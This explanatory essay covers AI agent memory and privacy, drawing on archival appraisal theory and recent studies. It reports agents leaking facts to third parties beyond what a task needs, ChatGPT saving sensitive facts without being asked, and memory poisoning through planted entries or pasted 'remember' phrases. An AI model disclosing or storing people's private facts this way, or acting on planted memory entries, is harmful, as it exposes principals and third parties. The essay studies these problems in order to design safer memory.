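In a separate experiment on five of the profiles, the researchers held the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added facts that were inappropriate for the task. As the store grew, GPT-5 leaked more, but the share of necessary facts it included stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence that over-retention causes disclosure, although the added facts might have been useful for other tasks.

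Many of the leaks involved the right subject but too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Telling it to put privacy first reduced the leaks, but it then left out more of what the office needed. Larger models did better only up to a point. Letting a model reason before answering reduced leaks with almost no downside.

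Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful is partly to blame, because a model can seem helpful by sharing everything it has. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) supports this. After fine-tuning for helpfulness, models got worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones, for example bringing an inheritance dispute into a visa application. *BenchPreS* tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences in messages to third parties where those preferences are out of place. The models that followed preferences most faithfully also misapplied them more often.

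Newer models still have trouble separating the facts a task requires from the facts they should leave alone. To schedule a meeting, an agent may need to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 invented workplace decisions, such as whether a hospital should discharge a patient. When one agent had access to everyone's information and an instruction to prioritise privacy, GPT-6 Astra picked out 19.3% of the facts it should have left alone, and Claude Fable 5.1 picked out 40.3%. Claude also found more of the facts it needed, 98.7% against GPT-6 Astra's 90.6%.

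These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues looked at the notes an agent gathered before deciding, not at a finished message to an outsider, and counted a fact if it appeared in any of three runs. Human reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the labels, so some are debatable.

How much GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed depended on the type of fact. It almost never brought up personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it included 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. The nurse's suspended licence probably belongs in this last group, because a landlord has an interest in a tenant's income.

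### Facts that become sensitive in combination

Nissenbaum retells an old puzzle about a party. A priest tells the guests that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions being the first person to confess to him. Each remark is harmless by itself, but together they reveal that this guest confessed to a murder.

An agent can combine remembered remarks in the same way. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions the date of an appointment in one session and its booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. If the user later asks for a packing list for the appointment, the agent may name the programme and the clinic in the list.

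The test included 288 cases like this, in which no single session gave the secret away and the final task didn't require it. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answers using each of six memory systems. Depending on the system, it stated the whole secret in at least two of three tries in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. With full transcripts, the figure was 22.9%. The memory systems leaked less partly because they had lost or failed to retrieve some of the pieces. Six other small open models also leaked in some cases with every memory system, but the test didn't use the large commercial models to write the answers.

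Disclosure also depended on the links between records. When Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that records shared, but left the service, place and date readable, disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. A write control that screens each new entry for sensitive content would miss these cases, because the entries reveal nothing sensitive until the last one arrives.

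### Shared accounts, breaches, advertisers and courts

In all the cases so far, the agent itself gives the information away. But people who share an account or device may also see stored information, and companies and courts can get it without going through the agent. The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others.

When a couple or a family shares an account, the system stores everything in one memory, as if they were one user. If one partner asks about divorce lawyers, the other might come across the subject in the saved facts or in an answer about weekend plans. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites a study of norms in shared accounts, so people do share them, but how often this exposes anyone is a guess. Gupta and colleagues took the closest measurements, in simulated offices where each employee had their own GPT-5.6 Sol agent. Adding memory, including a store that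 all the agents could read, raised the share of needed facts that the agents found by 14 to 25 percentage points. It also raised the share of facts exposed to the wrong colleague from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy.

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The theft of a store of agent memories would probably be worse, because a profile summary saves the thief from reading through years of chats. This is an inference from the contents of such a store, which would be extensive. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites analyses of real conversation logs in which people shared health details freely, and other studies in which users had an incomplete picture of what ChatGPT's memory held.

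Secondary use means that the provider uses the information for a purpose other than serving the principal, such as training models on chats or targeting advertisements. It doesn't require a leak, and companies announce it themselves. In October 2025, for example, Meta said that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements, except on topics such as health and religion. People also fear that an advertiser or insurer could learn what a particular person told their agent, but that remains only a fear.

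Secondary use is hard to handle under contextual integrity, because the provider already has the information and can reuse it without sharing it with anyone new. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of the theory, wants to add use as a sixth part of the norm. Nissenbaum has come to think this may be necessary, partly because a company that can't buy certain data can sometimes buy the firm that holds it.

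Courts and police obtain users' chats. In October 2025, US prosecutors cited a suspect's ChatGPT prompts in the criminal complaint over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. Earlier, in a copyright case, a US court had ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. These cases concerned chats, but the provider also stores saved facts, and a legal demand could cover those just as easily.

### Planted and mistaken entries

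An agent may also store wrong information because it misunderstood its principal or saved a false statement from an outsider's document. If the outsider planted the statement on purpose, researchers call this memory poisoning.

A false statement saved to persistent memory can affect replies whenever the system retrieves it, rather than only for the rest of the session. Ding and colleagues point out that a planted entry may take effect long after the session in which the agent saved it, when the surrounding text that might have raised suspicion is gone. Screening the current prompt doesn't repair the damage, because the entry is already in storage and looks like any other saved fact. Any copies derived from the entry repeat the error too.

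An expiry date limits how long a bad entry can affect the agent's work. Suppose an agent has 20 sessions a month and retrieves a bad entry in one out of ten. The entry affects about 24 sessions in a year, but only two if it expires after a month. This works only if anything the agent derives from the entry keeps the original expiry date. Otherwise the expiry period starts again with each new summary. Expiry also doesn't prevent harm during the first month, when a single bad payment can do all the damage.

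If the system labels each stored line with its source, it can refuse to let a line that came from a web page, rather than from the principal, authorise a payment or change a contact's address. Once someone discovers that a source was bad, they can also use the label to find everything else that came from it. The software has to check the label, because a model that only reads it may ignore it. Source labels don't help when the principal made the mistake.

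*Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a memory in which each entry has a source and a sensitivity score, and compares six ways of forgetting in 300 simulated runs. A hybrid method did best on a combined measure of coherence, task completion, social recall, privacy and cost. This suggests an agent can forget deliberately without becoming useless, but the measure did not include resistance to planted entries.

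### Whether rules at the moment of sharing are enough

A provider might reply that it doesn't need to delete anything as long as the agent checks each fact before sharing it. The theory of contextual integrity partly supports this, since it doesn't treat storing a fact as a violation in itself. Deletion can also remove facts that are needed later. Next week the nurse's lawyer may need the date of the suspension, and an agent that has deleted it will have to ask for it again.

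*EP-Mem* (2026) lets users set what the agent may disclose to people in different relationships to them. A simpler approach is to sort the memories before the model sees them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grouped them under headings such as health, finance and housing, and let a model add others where needed. On the leakage cases of *PersistBench*, the average failure rate across seven models fell by 8.8 percentage points from 56.2%, and the models became slightly better at using helpful memories. But the headings only guide the model, which still receives every fact. Some facts also belong under more than one heading, such as a suspended licence, which concerns both employment and the law.

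Filters that check the finished answer work best. Yang and colleagues tested a second model that removed disallowed details from the answer or blocked it entirely. This cut the disclosure rate from 13.9% to zero with one memory system and from 11.1% to 0.3% with another. A privacy instruction alone lowered the first system's rate only to 13.2%. However, the filter received information about what each task permitted, which an agent in ordinary use would have to work out for itself.

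Gupta and colleagues tested two filters on GPT-5.6 Sol that had to judge which facts to share. Both cut the share of inappropriate facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts also fell, from 97.0% to 74.6% with one filter and 77.9% with the other. Giving each user a separate agent that could see only that user's information had a similar effect. With Claude Fable 5.1, the share of inappropriate facts fell from 40.3% to 11.4%, and the share of necessary facts fell from 98.7% to 67.5%. Every task could be solved correctly without improper disclosure, so the loss came from the agents' poor judgement about what to share.

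Rules applied at the moment of sharing are therefore worth having, but deletion is still necessary. A filter that lets through 6% of inappropriate facts leaks more in total as the store grows and the agent sends more messages. Rules also have to anticipate disclosures, which is difficult when a secret can be pieced together from a date, a booking code and a directory entry. And the agent's rules can't stop a thief, provider or court from reading the store directly.

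Deleting a fact protects against all of these, but the agent can then no longer use it. The date of the nurse's suspension is still very useful while the case is open, so the agent should keep it and restrict who can receive it. The booking code has no use once the appointment is over, so the agent can delete it then without any loss to the principal.

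## Deciding what is worth keeping

Most of what a principal tells an agent is harder to judge than the nurse's suspension date or an old booking code. Archivists have argued for about a century over how to appraise such material, and their theories lead to different designs for an agent's memory.

### Who should choose, and for whose benefit

The First World War produced, by one estimate, as many records as the Public Record Office already held. Hilary Jenkinson, a British archivist who wrote a manual on archives after the war, still thought archivists should not choose which ones to keep. Tschan (2002) explains in *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* that Jenkinson trusted records because an office had made and kept them for its own business, without thinking of historians. In his view, an archivist who picks out the important ones adds a personal judgement to the collection,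 and nobody can predict what later researchers will want. He thought only the office that created the records should be allowed to destroy them, based on its own practical needs.

Jenkinson's "Golden Rule" for that office was to keep its papers so complete and orderly that if an accident wiped out the entire staff, a successor could carry on with little trouble. Keeping too many papers would break the rule, as would keeping too few. A principal can apply the same test by imagining that a new agent takes over tomorrow. The new agent would need to know about the nut allergy, the open insurance claim and the spending limit, but not the restaurants that the old one looked up in March. By Jenkinson's reasoning, the principal should also decide what to destroy, and the provider should not keep chats just because they might turn out to be useful.

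Jenkinson's point about prediction has some experimental support. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) kept every source conversation and built a small, fresh memory for each question. A former employer, for example, belongs in a CV but can mislead an agent asked where someone works now. With GPT-5.6-Luna, this method correctly answered 92% of questions about long conversations, 94% of those about facts that had changed, and 74% of those that required a chain of updated facts. When the model that compiled the memory could not see the question, the scores fell to 78%, 82% and 56%. They fell further, to 69%, 60% and 51%, when outdated facts stayed in the compiled memory. Keeping everything can therefore produce good answers if the system chooses carefully what to use, but a thief or a court could still obtain the full archive.

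Theodore Schellenberg of the US National Archives had more records to deal with, because the federal government created seven times as many between 1930 and 1952 as it had from 1776 to 1930. He made selection the archivist's main task, which Jenkinson called "dangerous". Schellenberg (1956) distinguished the primary value of records, which is their use to the office that made them, from their secondary value to everyone else. A national archive exists to serve everyone else, but a personal agent serves its principal, so an advertiser's or model trainer's interest in a note is no reason to keep it. A grandchild's interest might be a reason, if the principal cares about that.

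Schellenberg divided secondary value into evidential and informational value. Records have evidential value if they show how an office was organised and what it did, and informational value if they contain information about the people, things and conditions it dealt with. The same record can have both. For an agent, an entry showing that it paid a plumber has mostly evidential value, while the plumber's phone number has informational value.

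In the 1990s, the consultant David Bearman and others argued that only evidence of business transactions should count as an electronic record. Henry (1998), in *Schellenberg in Cyberspace*, objected that this definition excludes informational value entirely. An agent that followed Bearman's definition would keep a complete list of the user's restaurant bookings but no record of their nut allergy.

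Terry Cook, at the National Archives of Canada, wanted archivists to study what an institution does before looking at its documents. In *Appraisal Methodology*, Cook (2001) has them rank its functions by importance, form a hypothesis about where the critical records are, and test it by spot-checking files. They also look for duplicates. For example, four Canadian departments held records on home insulation programmes, and archivists who appraised each department separately would probably have kept all four sets.

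An agent's designer could work the same way, listing what the agent does for the principal, such as paying bills, booking travel and drafting letters, and deciding what each job requires. Booking travel requires the name on the passport and a seat preference, but usually not the reason for the trip. Reading a sample of stored entries would then show what the designer had overlooked. Critics of Cook's approach replied that it only moves the value judgement from documents to functions, since someone still has to say which functions matter. That is a serious problem for a national archive, but a personal agent's principal can tell it which functions matter to them.

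In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea. They argue that no fact is important in itself, because one person may want complete records of work and none of their errands. Their agent had a written policy for each kind of conversation partner and revised it every week from the user's feedback. On five invented ten-week stories, it answered 84.35% of questions correctly, against 80.0% for the memory package Mem0, and it stored 9% fewer items. The reduction was small because the agent still kept about four-fifths of the facts it should have skipped. When the store contained only the right facts, accuracy reached 96.2%, almost the same as with the complete conversations (96.8%). But the researchers wrote the questions from those same facts, so the test can't show how often people need something that nobody thought to keep.

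The current National Archives guide gives agencies more practical reasons to keep a record. All records have administrative value, meaning they help the agency do its work, though a help desk ticket is useful only briefly and a programme directive may be useful for years. Records have fiscal value if they document money and legal value if they protect someone's rights. These categories are convenient for an agent because each reason eventually stops applying. A hotel booking helps until the trip is over, and a landlord's promise to return a deposit matters until the money arrives.

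### The log of what the agent did

Schellenberg thought an archive should keep some evidential records even if nobody can foresee a use for them. They contain "proof of each agency's faithful stewardship of the responsibilities delegated to it". A personal agent also acts on delegated responsibility when it spends money, accepts terms and sends letters in the principal's name. If a plumber's bill for €180 appears twice on a bank statement, the principal needs to find out what the agent paid, when, and which instruction allowed it. Losing a note about oat milk matters less, because the principal can mention it again.

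The log therefore needs a different rule from Jenkinson's. He left destruction to whoever created the records, but the agent creates the log, and an agent that can delete its log can delete the evidence of its own mistakes. A provider that might be liable for those mistakes could also delete the evidence if it controlled the log. Deletion should follow a fixed schedule or the principal's decision.

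An adequate log can be small. Records staff at the US Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices and rationing during the Second World War, documented every aspect of its programmes with less than 1% of its files. An agent could record the date, the action, the recipient, the amount and the instruction it relied on. An entry such as "Sent a letter to the insurer at the principal's request" is enough and doesn't need to include the diagnosis in the letter.

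A summary can't replace the original records. A historian at the same office proposed destroying files once someone had written a good narrative history from them, but Schellenberg disagreed because official histories reflect their writers' biases. Similarly, an agent that misread an instruction will probably repeat the misreading when it later summarizes what it did. Schellenberg also noticed that the most important matters often have the thinnest records, partly because people settle them by telephone. An agent's log therefore has to include spoken approvals such as "yes, go ahead."

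### What to weigh before saving a fact

When deciding whether to keep a fact about its principal, an agent should first consider how often it expects to use it. It needs a home address for every delivery, but may need the details of a legal dispute only once. *What should AI forget?* argues that a fact's usefulness in the current conversation does not justify keeping it afterward. The study's participants often had to share something private to get any help, for instance with a relationship or a legal problem.

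This has to be weighed against the burden of asking the user again. Repeating most facts takes a few seconds, but explaining an access need for the fortieth time is a burden beyond the time it takes. The disabled participants in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* welcomed memory because it spared them from repeating themselves.

An error can result in anything from a bad coffee to a dangerous dose of medicine. More serious consequences don't always make a fact more worth storing. The agent should confirm a fact that could cause serious harm if wrong before each use anyway, so storing it saves little.

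Sensitivity is harder to judge than privacy laws suggest. *What should AI forget?* collected 179 incidents from 146 US adults who had wanted an AI to forget something, and sorted the information into 15 categories. Some are familiar, such as health, finances and political beliefs. Others, such as a poor opinion of oneself or tensions with friends and colleagues, rarely appear in legal definitions. Sensitivity can also vary within a category. Someone may be happy for an agent to remember that they work in tech but not that they are looking for another job. The study recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it doesn't show how common these wishes are.

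People also differ in what they want an agent to remember. One participant in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* didn't mind the assistant having information about skin problems but might not want it to remember questions about "feminine health". Another wanted nothing medical saved. A standard list of sensitive topics is a reasonable starting point, but the principal has to be able to change it.

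An agent's inferences are wrong more often than the principal's own statements, and they can be more upsetting when they surface, because the principal never chose to disclose them. The instructions for extracting memories in *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, forbid saving the assistant's own speculation or anything that a question only implies. If a user asks "is my shoe broken?", the agent must not record that the shoe is broken.

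Before saving information, an agent can check whether another system already holds it. Schellenberg called this the test of uniqueness and wanted archivists to apply it before judging a record's importance, because they can check for duplicates but can only guess at importance. Canada approved the destruction of ordinary case files on employment insurance and pensions partly because it was keeping tax records. An agent with access to a calendar doesn't need its own copy of a flight time. If the principal moves an appointment or the airline changes a flight, someone will probably update the calendar, and the agent's copy will be wrong. The agent only needs to save where to look, as long as it keeps its access to the calendar.

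### Facts about other people

An agent also learns a lot about people who have never used it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants designed for one user, notes that users' conversations, images and videos contain information about other people. Models leaked more information in conversations with several people than in comparable one-to-one settings, and a single leak could reach everyone present. When several people shared a memory, deletion and access controls did not always work consistently for all of them.

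People other than the user usually can't see, correct or delete what the agent has stored about them, and they may not know that it exists. The user's wishes don't settle whether the agent should keep this information. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to remember a partner's emotional reactions. By their standard, a good memory policy would follow that preference, even though the partner has no say.

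An agent would be nearly useless if it stored nothing about other people, since it needs facts such as a colleague's email address, a sister's birthday and a child's allergies. A workable rule is to store a fact only if the other person would expect the principal to write it down. People give out an email address so that others will use it, but a friend who shares a secret expects the principal to remember it without storing it with a company.

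### When storing a fact pays

These considerations fit into one rule. A fact is worth storing only if

$$u \times b > e$$

where *u* is the number of uses per year, *b* is the benefit per use and *e* is the yearly exposure cost. The benefit per use is

$$b = s - q \times w$$

where *s* is what the principal saves compared with asking again or looking the fact up elsewhere, *q* is the chance that the fact is wrong when the agent uses it, and *w* is the cost of acting on it if it is wrong. The exposure cost adds up every way the fact could reach the wrong person:

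$$e = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Here *p* is the chance that it happens in a given year and *h* is the harm if it does, including harm to people other than the principal. *s* is lower if another system also holds the fact, and *q* is higher if the fact is the agent's guess. If *b* is negative, more uses make things worse. An agent's guess that someone can safely eat nuts might save ten seconds at each meal, but it is never worth storing.

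The amounts in the table are rough guesses for an imagined principal who values an hour at about €20.

| Memory | Uses a year | Benefit per use | Yearly benefit | Yearly exposure cost | Store it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee order | 50 | €0.10 | €5 | €0.10 | Yes |
| Home address | 40 | €0.20 | €8 | €1 | Yes |
| Job title | 10 | €0.10 | €1 | €0.05 | Yes |
| Friend's pregnancy, told in confidence | 2 | €1 | €2 | €10 | No |
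| Diagnosis mentioned while drafting a letter | 1 | €2 | €2 | €25 | No |
| One-time hotel code, after the stay | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0.01 | No |
| Order never to pay over €200 without asking | 3 | €50 | €150 | €1 | Yes |
| Tax receipt, only copy | 1 | €60 | €60 | €0.50 | Yes |

Nobody can estimate these amounts precisely, but a designer rarely has to. Dividing the exposure cost by the benefit per use gives the number of uses at which storage breaks even. That number is one a year for the coffee order, between 12 and 13 a year for the diagnosis, and one in fifty years for the spending limit. It is usually obvious whether actual use is above or below the threshold.

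Remembering a coffee order carries little risk, because a mistake spoils only one drink. The exposure cost of a home address is €1 a year, assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of harm worth €1,000. For someone hiding from a violent former partner, a chance of one in a hundred and a harm of €50,000 might be closer, which makes the cost €500 a year. That person's agent should ask for the address each time, even if other people's agents can store it, so the decision shouldn't depend on the type of information alone.

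A job title is nearly public, so the main risk in storing it is that it goes out of date. An old title is embarrassing in an email signature, but it could be a false statement in a loan application, so the agent should confirm the title before using it there.

Knowing about the friend's pregnancy could help the agent choose a restaurant or suggest a present. The table is based on an assumed 2% chance each year that the news gets out and €500 of harm if it does, most of it to the friend and the friendship. Once the friend has announced the pregnancy, the exposure cost drops to almost nothing and the agent can save the information. If the agent waits until then, the principal has to mention the pregnancy one more time.

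For the diagnosis, the table assumes a one in two hundred chance of harm worth €5,000, such as a lost job offer. The principal mentioned the diagnosis to get a letter written. Some participants in *What should AI forget?* had not thought about storage when they shared something. The draft may not show whose diagnosis it is, as people also write letters for their parents. But if the principal starts asking for help with the illness twice a week, the yearly benefit of saving the diagnosis rises to about €200, and the agent should offer to save it.

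The hotel code is worth storing before the stay, because losing it could leave someone locked out at midnight. After the stay it has no use, so even a small risk of exposing it is too much.

The spending limit is an instruction, and *DyadMem* puts explicit orders about what an agent must always or never do in a separate class. The table assumes that, without the limit, the agent would make three payments a year that the principal would have stopped or reduced, at an average loss of €50. Even this memory carries some risk, because a fraudster who learned the limit could send a bill for €199. The larger danger is that the agent fails to recognise the order. Schellenberg observed that policies usually arise from particular transactions and are filed with them. A principal may well set the limit while complaining about a pair of headphones, and an agent that files the remark under headphones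 will not find it when it pays for a sofa.

The tax receipt has fiscal value because it supports a deduction that saves €60 of tax. If the receipt is already in the principal's accounts folder, a second copy saves only a short search, worth perhaps €0.30, which is less than the exposure cost. In that case, the agent should save the folder's location instead.

Schellenberg warned that no technique could reduce the judging of value to "a mechanical operation", and that applies to this rule too. It weighs each fact separately, although harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. It also treats the principal's convenience as if it could make up for harm to the friend. The agent should not store a confidence that belongs to someone else unless the principal asks, even when the rule favours storing it.

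### Total recall against expiry by default

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, would have found most of this selection unnecessary. "Forgetting is not a feature, it's a flaw", he told CNN, as quoted in Microsoft's *In Reply to CNN Interview with Gordon Bell on His New Book*. His project, MyLifeBits, began in 1998 when a colleague asked to scan some of his books, according to Communications of the ACM's *Collect Yourself Before You Forget Yourself*. Bell then digitised the important documents of his long career, and the project kept growing. By 2009, his archive included conversations, phone calls, photos, CDs, articles, home videos and emails (Microsoft, 2009). Recording one's life in this way became known as lifelogging.

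The book was *Total Recall*, written with Jim Gemmell. Blanchette, an information scholar at UCLA, reviewed it together with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's *Delete*, which appeared in the same year and reaches the opposite conclusion. Bell argues for keeping everything because of what people could do with the records. Doctors would have a detailed history of a patient's diet, exercise and vital signs instead of a vague account, and new employees could search their predecessors' files. Bell was not very worried about surveillance, because millions of individuals and private bodies would control the recordings rather than one central authority. This argument is much weaker for commercial agents, because a handful of providers hold the memories of many people.

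Mayer-Schönberger argues that people used to forget by default because remembering took effort, and that cheap storage and good search have reversed this. In his view, institutions that hold lasting records gain power over individuals, who start to censor themselves. He also thinks people who can always call up the details of the past find it harder to generalise from them and to act in the present. He proposes that software make users choose an expiry date whenever they save a file, just as they choose a name and a folder, partly to remind them that information loses its value.

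Blanchette thinks both books exaggerate how well digital storage works as memory. Disks crash, file formats become obsolete, and someone has to label a photo before anyone can find it. Bell also selected what to record. He wanted everything he read, but not everything other people sent him, an appraisal rule Jenkinson might have approved of. Blanchette adds that companies already have what Mayer-Schönberger wants for individuals, namely retention rules and trained staff who destroy records on schedule.

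Bell thought it "almost a sure bet" that lifelogging would be common within a decade. In 2016, CIO's *Lifelogging is dead (for now)* reported that most social media users had no interest in an app that collected their posts into an archive. Agents with memory on by default have since given many people a partial lifelog that they never set out to make. Unlike Bell, these people have not decided that the effort and risk are worth it.

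Expiry by default is the better starting point for an agent, but Mayer-Schönberger's version has two weaknesses. First, it requires a decision about every item, and someone who chats with an agent all day will soon click through the question without reading it. Setting one period for each record series avoids most of that work. Second, expiry isn't always safe. If an order never to pay over €200 lapses, the agent starts making large payments and the principal finds out only afterwards. The agent just has to ask again when a standing permission to pay the rent lapses. Restrictions on the agent should therefore last until the principal withdraws them, while permissions can expire.

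Forgetting also causes losses that are hard to express in minutes saved. In the interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), several users of AI companions worried more that the company would lose their data than that it would have too much. One feared losing conversations with a companion they really liked. People who use an agent to book trains may not feel this way, but some will also use the same agent as a companion. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) similarly argues that a shared experience may explain how a routine between a household robot and its user came about, even if remembering it doesn't help the robot with its chores. A summary such as "the user likes to be comforted" loses that history. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how much people would miss the history.

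A principal who values old conversations can archive them instead of keeping them in the agent's working memory or destroying them. Blanchette describes the records of Brobeck, Phleger & Harrison, a bankrupt Silicon Valley law firm that had served thousands of internet companies. The records are too confidential to open, so the historian David Kirsch helped set up a closed archive with rules meant to let researchers study them without disclosing clients' secrets. An agent could similarly move old conversations to a file that the principal can open but the agent can't search. The conversations would then no longer affect the agent's answers or appear in letters it writes. A thief or a court could still obtain the file, so this suits a year of chats about the garden better than a friend's secret.

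## Getting the agent to apply the criteria

An agent decides mid-conversation whether to save something, usually while doing another job. Good criteria for what to keep have no effect unless the agent applies them at that moment.

### Who decides at present

Principals seldom decide what the agent remembers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had requested their data from OpenAI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated it. ChatGPT had saved facts with an internal tool called "bio", which left a trace in the records, so the researchers could match each saved fact with the message before it. They found 2,050 saved facts across 65 of the users.

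Only 84 of these facts (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a detectable request. The true share saved on request may be somewhat higher, because the search phrases the paper lists are all English, and 48 of the 80 users lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

About 28% of the saved facts contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as a name. About 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health data. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o's classifications matched those of human reviewers only 74% of the time. By a separate count, 52% of the entries described the person's state of mind. Most of these were wishes and goals, but some recorded feelings such as loneliness.

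Accuracy was less of a problem. GPT-4o classified 77% of the entries as stating or paraphrasing something the user had written, and another 14% as following logically from it. Some of the remaining 9% probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. Others were guesses, such as "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for bands like Nirvana.

### What providers tell their models to save

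OpenAI's published rules, as Dash and colleagues describe them, let ChatGPT save preferences, recurring tasks and anything the user asks it to remember. It should not save trivial or short-lived details, and it should save sensitive data, such as religion or health, only if the user asks. ChatGPT did not follow these rules consistently. Even if all 84 requests to remember something had concerned sensitive data, it would still have saved about 60 sensitive entries that nobody asked for.

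OpenAI's current help page warns users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory. The company's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, commits it to safeguarding people's privacy, but that commitment is too general to settle whether ChatGPT should save a particular remark. The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list for the August 2026 version concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, not memory.

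Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how Claude should act, generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but Anthropic has set several strict rules for memory. By default, Claude doesn't save anything about health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. The first time it declines to save such information, it shows a notice that lets the user change the setting. After that, it shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. In older versions of the mobile app, which can't display this notice, Claude doesn't save the item. It never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

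Broad categories like these are easy to explain, but they don't reflect how useful a fact is. A nut allergy is health information, so by default Claude won't save it, even though forgetting it could be dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as one reason users might want to turn the setting on. The rules also cover only saved memories. A remark about an illness stays in the conversation where the user made it, and on paid plans Claude can search past conversations.

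### Fixed rules and scores

Suppose a principal writes, "My back is bad again, so move Thursday's meeting to next week. And don't book anything before ten any more." The agent should save only the instruction about early bookings. The calendar will show the meeting's new date, and the principal mentioned the back trouble only to explain the change.

The simplest write control is a list of fixed rules in ordinary software. The software splits the message into statements and checks each one against the list. It rejects the remark about the principal's back, which matches a list of health terms, and the request to move the meeting, which names a day in the near future. It saves the last statement because the words "don't" and "any more" match a pattern for standing instructions. Anyone can read the rules and predict the result. But because the rules only match words, they might miss the health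 reference in "I'm seeing Dr Okafor on Mondays again", which contains no obvious health term, and a crude rule might reject "I'm back in Leeds for good" because of the word "back".

A score allows finer distinctions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe a system called A-MAC that scores each candidate memory *m*:

$$S(m) = w_1U(m) + w_2C(m) + w_3N(m) + w_4R(m) + w_5T(m)$$

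*U* is a language model's estimate of how useful the memory will be. *C* measures how closely the memory's wording matches the conversation, which helps to keep out made-up details. *N* is higher when the memory is less similar to anything already stored. *R* stands for recency and halves about every 69 hours. *T* depends on the type of statement, and is higher for preferences and facts about identity than for passing states. The system stores a memory if its score reaches a threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the weights *w* that worked best on conversations with known right answers.

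For every 100 memories worth keeping in new conversations, A-MAC admitted 97, along with about 136 that weren't worth keeping. A-mem, which leaves the judgement to a language model, admitted all 100 and about 170 others. The type of statement was A-MAC's most useful signal. Removing it lowered A-MAC's F1 score, which accounts for both missed memories and wrongly admitted ones, from 0.583 to 0.476. Removing any other signal lowered the score by less than 0.03.

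All five signals concern how useful or reliable a memory is, not how much harm it could do if exposed. *T* is even higher for facts about identity, which include some of the most sensitive ones. A designer using such a score for a personal agent would have to subtract a penalty for exposure risk or screen out sensitive facts beforehand.

Fixed rules can also determine what to remove later. MaRS, the memory design by Alqithami, limits the total amount of stored text and applies one of six policies when the store exceeds the limit. The first three remove the oldest entries, the least recently used ones, or random ones. The fourth gives each entry a priority that fades with time and removes the entries with the lowest priority, and the fifth condenses related entries into a summary. The sixth is a hybrid that combines several of these methods in stages. It scored highest, at about 0.911, on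 the accompanying benchmark, FiFA, which simulates agents under five storage limits.

These policies take effect only when the store is full. If a provider sets a high limit, a sensitive note could stay for years because the store hasn't filled up.

### A prompted model with memory tools

ChatGPT's bio tool let the language model decide what to save. In this kind of write control, the developer writes a prompt that describes a tool for saving and gives instructions about what to save. If the model judges something in the principal's message worth keeping, it writes a short note and calls the tool to save it.

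A model can often tell from context that Dr Okafor is a physiotherapist, and it can shorten the instruction of 3 November to "Book nothing before 10:00". But it could also save "has recurring back problems", and the developer can't tell from the model's instructions whether it will.

The model may also mistake someone else's words for a request. *FORGETMENOT* tested this by having a simulated user paste in text, such as an email, that contained phrases like "remember" or "save this", and then ask for help with an ordinary task. Compared with chats without these phrases, the storage of sensitive details rose by 25% in Copilot, 15% in Claude and 10% in Gemini. The tests ran in June and July 2026, and Anthropic has since changed how Claude's memory works.

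Better instructions may not be enough. Chen and colleagues tested how well AdaMem, their system that revises its own written policy, followed that policy. In half the runs, the simulated user corrected wrong answers and stated what the agent should remember. In the other half, the user only corrected the answers, and the agent had to infer the preference. The table shows the results when DeepSeek-V4-Flash saved the memories, with Mem0 for comparison.

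| | User states the preference | User only corrects answers |
|---|---|---|
| How well AdaMem's written policy matched the preference in week 10 | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| Wanted facts saved by Mem0 | 88.9% | 86.6% |
| Wanted facts saved by AdaMem | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| Unwanted facts left out by Mem0 | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Unwanted facts left out by AdaMem | 20.1% | 18.1% |

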